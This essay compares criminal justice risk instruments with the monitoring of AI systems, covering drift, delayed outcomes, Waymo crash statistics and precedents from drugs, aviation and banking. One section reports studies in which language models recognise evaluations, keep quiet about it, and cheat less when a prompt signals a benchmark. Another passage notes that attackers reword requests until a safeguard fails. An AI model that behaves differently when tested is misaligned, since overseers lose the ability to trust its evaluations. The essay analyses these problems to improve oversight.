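The objection that standards would be premature is weak for a score that predicts one recorded event. Illinois researchers were comparing predicted with actual violation rates before 1951, and the method has needed no breakthrough since. The objection is stronger for general-purpose assistants. Practitioners told NIST that they lacked baselines and reliable ways to judge answers. If a law required providers to report one score, such as user approval or the result of a fixed set of questions, they would have a reason to train for that score, and it would soon become a worse measure of quality. A legislator could more safely require providers to state what they measure, repeat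 the measurement on a schedule and publish any change of method.

The Dutch case provides the best evidence for the third objection, that new duties will produce documents instead of checks. EU data protection law already required a written assessment of the privacy risks of all four Dutch instruments, but *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* found that none existed. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had also published conditions, including continuous monitoring of quality, for using variables that may stand in for ethnicity, such as OxRec's neighbourhood score. The service had not met these conditions. It also said that the neighbourhood score changed the estimates by only 0 to 2 per cent on average, which makes the variable hard to justify.

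Another requirement to write a plan could easily have ended the same way. The change came from an outside inspection, which began in January 2025 and included reading the code. This supports spending more on inspectors who can test software, and it suggests that the EU's voluntary template matters less than whether national supervisors will have such inspectors.

The inspectors also asked the probation service to validate its instruments periodically and report on its progress every six months. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid replied that the service would follow all the recommendations, draw up an evaluation protocol and verify all of OxRec's software before using it again. These commitments are more specific than anything in Article 72, and the six-monthly report lets someone outside the service regularly ask whether the tests took place.

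## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

The argument that risk instruments are a precedent for AI depends on five premises:

1. The system stays fixed while the world around it changes.
2. Success means getting one definable outcome right.
3. The outcomes arrive late, and some never arrive.
4. The operator lacks the means or the motive to check.
5. Neither the system nor the people who deal with it adapt to the test.

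The comparison can hold in one respect and fail in another, because its premises support different lessons. For a company that replaces its model every few months, a warning about scores left unchanged for sixteen years matters less, but a warning about late outcomes may matter more. Where the comparison holds also depends on whether the model is a narrow one that predicts a single event or a general-purpose assistant.

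### Does the system stay fixed?

The comparison holds for most narrow AI models, which stay fixed after deployment as criminal risk instruments do. The British score for predicting deaths after heart surgery is a formula like a bail score, and it went out of date in much the same way. Some developers retrain their models on a schedule, but each model stays fixed between updates.

Providers of general-purpose assistants replace their models much faster. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Mythos 5. By mid-November it had released versions 5.1 and 5.2. Because the cards had become so frequent, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of one of them, concentrates on what had changed. A provider working at this pace is unlikely to keep one model in service as long as New York kept its bail tool.

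AI companies replace their models quickly, which creates a problem that courts did not have. If a company releases a new version every three months and studies how its assistant's career advice turns out after a year, its users will be four versions further on by the time it has results. The results may apply to the latest model, but the company can't assume so. In Anthropic's tests of aligned behaviour, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the older Mythos Preview. By version 5.1, Anthropic had also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

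The instructions and filters around a model can stay fixed for much longer than the model itself. A business may write instructions for one version and never review them, or keep using a filter that it tuned to last year's requests. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops found it hard to keep up with vendors' releases and to make sure they could monitor each new feature before using it. Instructions and filters can go out of date just as a bail form does. So can an open-weight model, because a downloaded copy stays the same until its owner replaces it.

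### Is there one outcome, and when does it arrive?

A narrow model has one outcome by design. In hospitals it often arrives within days, although treatment can change it.

An assistant as a whole has no such outcome, but some of its uses do. An insurer that uses an assistant to sort claims can count the decisions that are overturned on appeal, and a software company can count the changes that its engineers later undo. An analyst can apply the parole researchers' method to these uses almost unchanged, but the method does not help when a person asks the same assistant whether to leave a marriage. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends more on the use than on the model, and each use needs its own measure. One workshop participant complained that calculating metrics differently for each use made it hard to build common monitoring tools.

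Averages are a poor guide to rare and severe harms. Suppose an assistant holds ten million conversations a day and gives seriously dangerous help in ten of them. Staff who read a random 1,000 conversations a day would find about one such case every three years. The provider has to search for these cases, for example with software that flags suspicious requests. The number it finds depends on how well it searches, just as the number of arrests depends on where the police look.

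Deliberate misuse of AI systems resembles the courts' experience even less. A defendant cannot change his past convictions, which are the main input to many instruments, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack can reword the request until it works. If a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Attackers also tell each other what works, so last month's failure rate may be a poor guide to this month's. The closest parallel in the parole literature is Ohlin's worry that prisoners would press inmate clerks to alter the reports.

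### Who can look, and who wants to?

AI providers are far better equipped than any court to check for drift. They can log every conversation, rerun a test at any time, compare two versions on live traffic and often restore the older one within hours. They can also give a new model last year's requests and compare its answers with the old ones, whereas a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

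The provider has most of these advantages, but thousands of businesses may build on its model. Rao and colleagues cite a transparency index which found that developers do not know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy them monitor this and share what they learn. If a fault spoils one conversation in 10,000, and 1,000 businesses each have 2,000 conversations, there will be about 200 failures. About 82 per cent of the businesses will see none, and another 16 per cent will see one and probably dismiss it. The provider has enough conversations to find the pattern, but customers complain to the businesses, so the provider may not know which answers were wrong.

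A fault in a popular language model can also spread much further than one in a risk instrument. It reaches every business that uses the model at about the same time, whereas most American risk instruments serve a single jurisdiction, so their errors stay local.

AI providers have more reason to check for some faults than for others. Defendants cannot choose a different bail tool, and few patients know that a model has scored them. Users of an AI assistant can cancel, as some did over Claude Code. This gives the provider a good reason to fix faults that users notice, but much less reason to look for faults that users enjoy, such as flattery, or for harms to people who are not its customers. On those problems, AI providers look much more like the agencies that let their checks lapse.

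### Models that recognise a test

A bail formula gives the same score whether an auditor or a court clerk fills in the form, but a language model may respond differently if it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, higher than most risk instruments achieve when predicting who will reoffend. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to near the American level within months.

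A model that recognises a test when asked about it may not notice one unprompted, and Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound. Models also don't always mention what they have noticed. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The previous model's figures were 72 and 11 per cent. Researchers who only search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested could therefore miss most cases.

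It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if they were behaving well because they were being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large difference. Giving the correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from giving a wrong one. A model that wrongly guesses a test's purpose may therefore look less safe than it is.

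*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying result for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. On a task designed to tempt it into cheating, the model took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence mentioning a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a safety test whose prompt revealed that it was a test would have made Fable 5.2 look much more honest than it was.

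Anthropic measures how often awareness of a test seems to influence what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is a serious gap because analysts need some idea of a bias's size to correct for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

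The fifth premise therefore fails for general-purpose systems but mostly holds for narrow ones. Hospital staff who know about an audit may fill in forms more carefully, but the audit does not change how the formula works. A closer precedent comes from the car industry, where Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their emissions while it lasted. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Nobody has to program a language model to behave differently in tests, and the OpenAI results show that the difference can be in either direction. The remedy is similar to the one for cars, which is to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track the gap.

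### Waymo: counting failures against miles driven

Waymo's driverless taxis are a narrow system whose outcomes are unusually well recorded. A crash is easier to define than a good answer, and the company learns of each crash at once and knows how far its cars have driven. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its published figures.

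| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 182 | 1,023 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The human rate includes an adjustment for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 per cent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Few AI systems have evidence this good from both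 the company and an outside organisation.

The outside check was possible only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for most of its competitors. The IIHS researchers also had to read the reports of 736 crashes and judge which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and only 22 per cent qualified. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

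A good crash rate did not reveal the problem that took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars had 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, so none would have counted in the table, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city, as it had in May. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cars kept entering construction zones after the corrections that followed the May pause.

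By the end of November, Waymo had issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One recall concerned closed lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had fixed one fault with a software change before filing the recall, but was still working on a remedy for the other. Waymo could take its whole fleet off freeways almost at once, whereas no court could withdraw a bad risk score that quickly from hundreds of courtrooms. But stopping a harmful use is easier than repairing the system, as Waymo's second pause in a year shows.

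The mileage record also mixes many versions of the system. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. If a new version drove 10 million miles, it would have about seven injury crashes at the old rate and about 13 if it were twice as dangerous. At the old rate, 13 or more would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Serious crashes are much too rare for this kind of comparison, since even a version ten times as dangerous would have a one-in-three chance of causing none over the same distance. Near misses such as the closed-lane incidents are more useful because there are more of them.

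### Drugs, aircraft and banks

Other industries have dealt with some of these problems for longer than the courts, or more successfully, and drug regulators have the most experience with rare harms. A trial of 3,000 patients has only a 26 per cent chance of including anyone who suffers a reaction that affects one person in 10,000. Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers after approval, and analysts look for reactions that make up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. If liver failure appears in 3 per cent of reports on a new drug and 0.3 per cent of reports on others, they have a reason to investigate, even without knowing how many people took the drug. AI incident databases could use the same method, since they also lack a count of how often each system is used.

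The method works badly when the harm is already common. Many people have heart attacks without taking any drug, and it took a randomised trial to get the painkiller Vioxx withdrawn in 2004. Errors in an assistant's everyday answers are probably also of a kind that is common without the assistant, which would make them hard to detect this way. Drug safety is also a less useful precedent for drift, because a pill's chemistry stays the same when social conditions such as the job market change.

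Aviation's main contribution is a way to get people to report their own mistakes. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system collects reports of near misses, which crash statistics leave out. Criminal justice has nothing comparable for staff who notice that a score looks wrong. Voluntary reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, though, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported.

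Banking is the closest comparison to the courts, because banks also use models to predict what people and markets will do. In guidance issued in 2011, American regulators told banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge it, and to compare its forecasts with outcomes. International rules adopted in 1996 went further for models of trading losses. These models forecast a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 per cent of days, or two or three times in 250 trading days. A bank whose losses exceeded the forecast five times in that period could have to hold more capital, and at ten times the multiplier used to set that capital rose by a third. New York's bail agency and the Dutch probation service had no rule that fixed an error threshold in advance and imposed an automatic penalty for crossing it. The 1996 rules did not prevent many banks' models from failing together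 in 2008, when markets behaved unlike anything in the models' data.

Criminal justice adds a long public record of fixed scores in a changing society, including a test of the same models on two generations. It also shows how decisions can hide or change the outcomes that analysts need. Lenders have this problem too, since they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid, but they publish much less about it. The people a risk instrument scores are not its customers, so the record also shows how long errors can last when the people they harm cannot go elsewhere. That is more useful for thinking about AI that employers, insurers or governments use on other people than about an assistant that people choose for themselves.

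### Should anyone reason about AI by analogy?

Some writers on AI distrust comparisons like these. Matthew Barnett, in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), objected that people often offer analogies as arguments when they have no detailed model of AI. Matthijs Maas, in *AI is Like…* (2023), collected dozens of analogies for AI and warned that a careless choice can push policy in the wrong direction. There is also a practical objection. Rao and colleagues cite Manheim and colleagues, who think that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. If even rules written for AI go out of date that quickly, rules borrowed from parole boards may do worse.

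Others have borrowed from older fields with good results. Sean McGregor (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database by comparing it to the aviation industry's practice of recording failures to avoid repeating them. Rao and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be overlooking useful work on monitoring in other fields. They cite Kemell and colleagues, who note that relevant research may exist but be "simply framed differently".

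Barnett's objection is a good answer to the argument that AI will go wrong because bail scores did. It has less force against lessons that follow from statistics. If a decision hides an outcome, the remaining outcomes can mislead an analyst in a court, a hospital or a software company, however different the three are otherwise. Manheim and colleagues' point about speed also does little to weaken such lessons, because comparing predictions with outcomes does not depend on the latest technology. The comparison is weaker for predictions about how organisations will behave. Anyone who expects AI companies to neglect their checks because New York and the Netherlands did is relying on only two cases and assuming that competing firms behave like public agencies.
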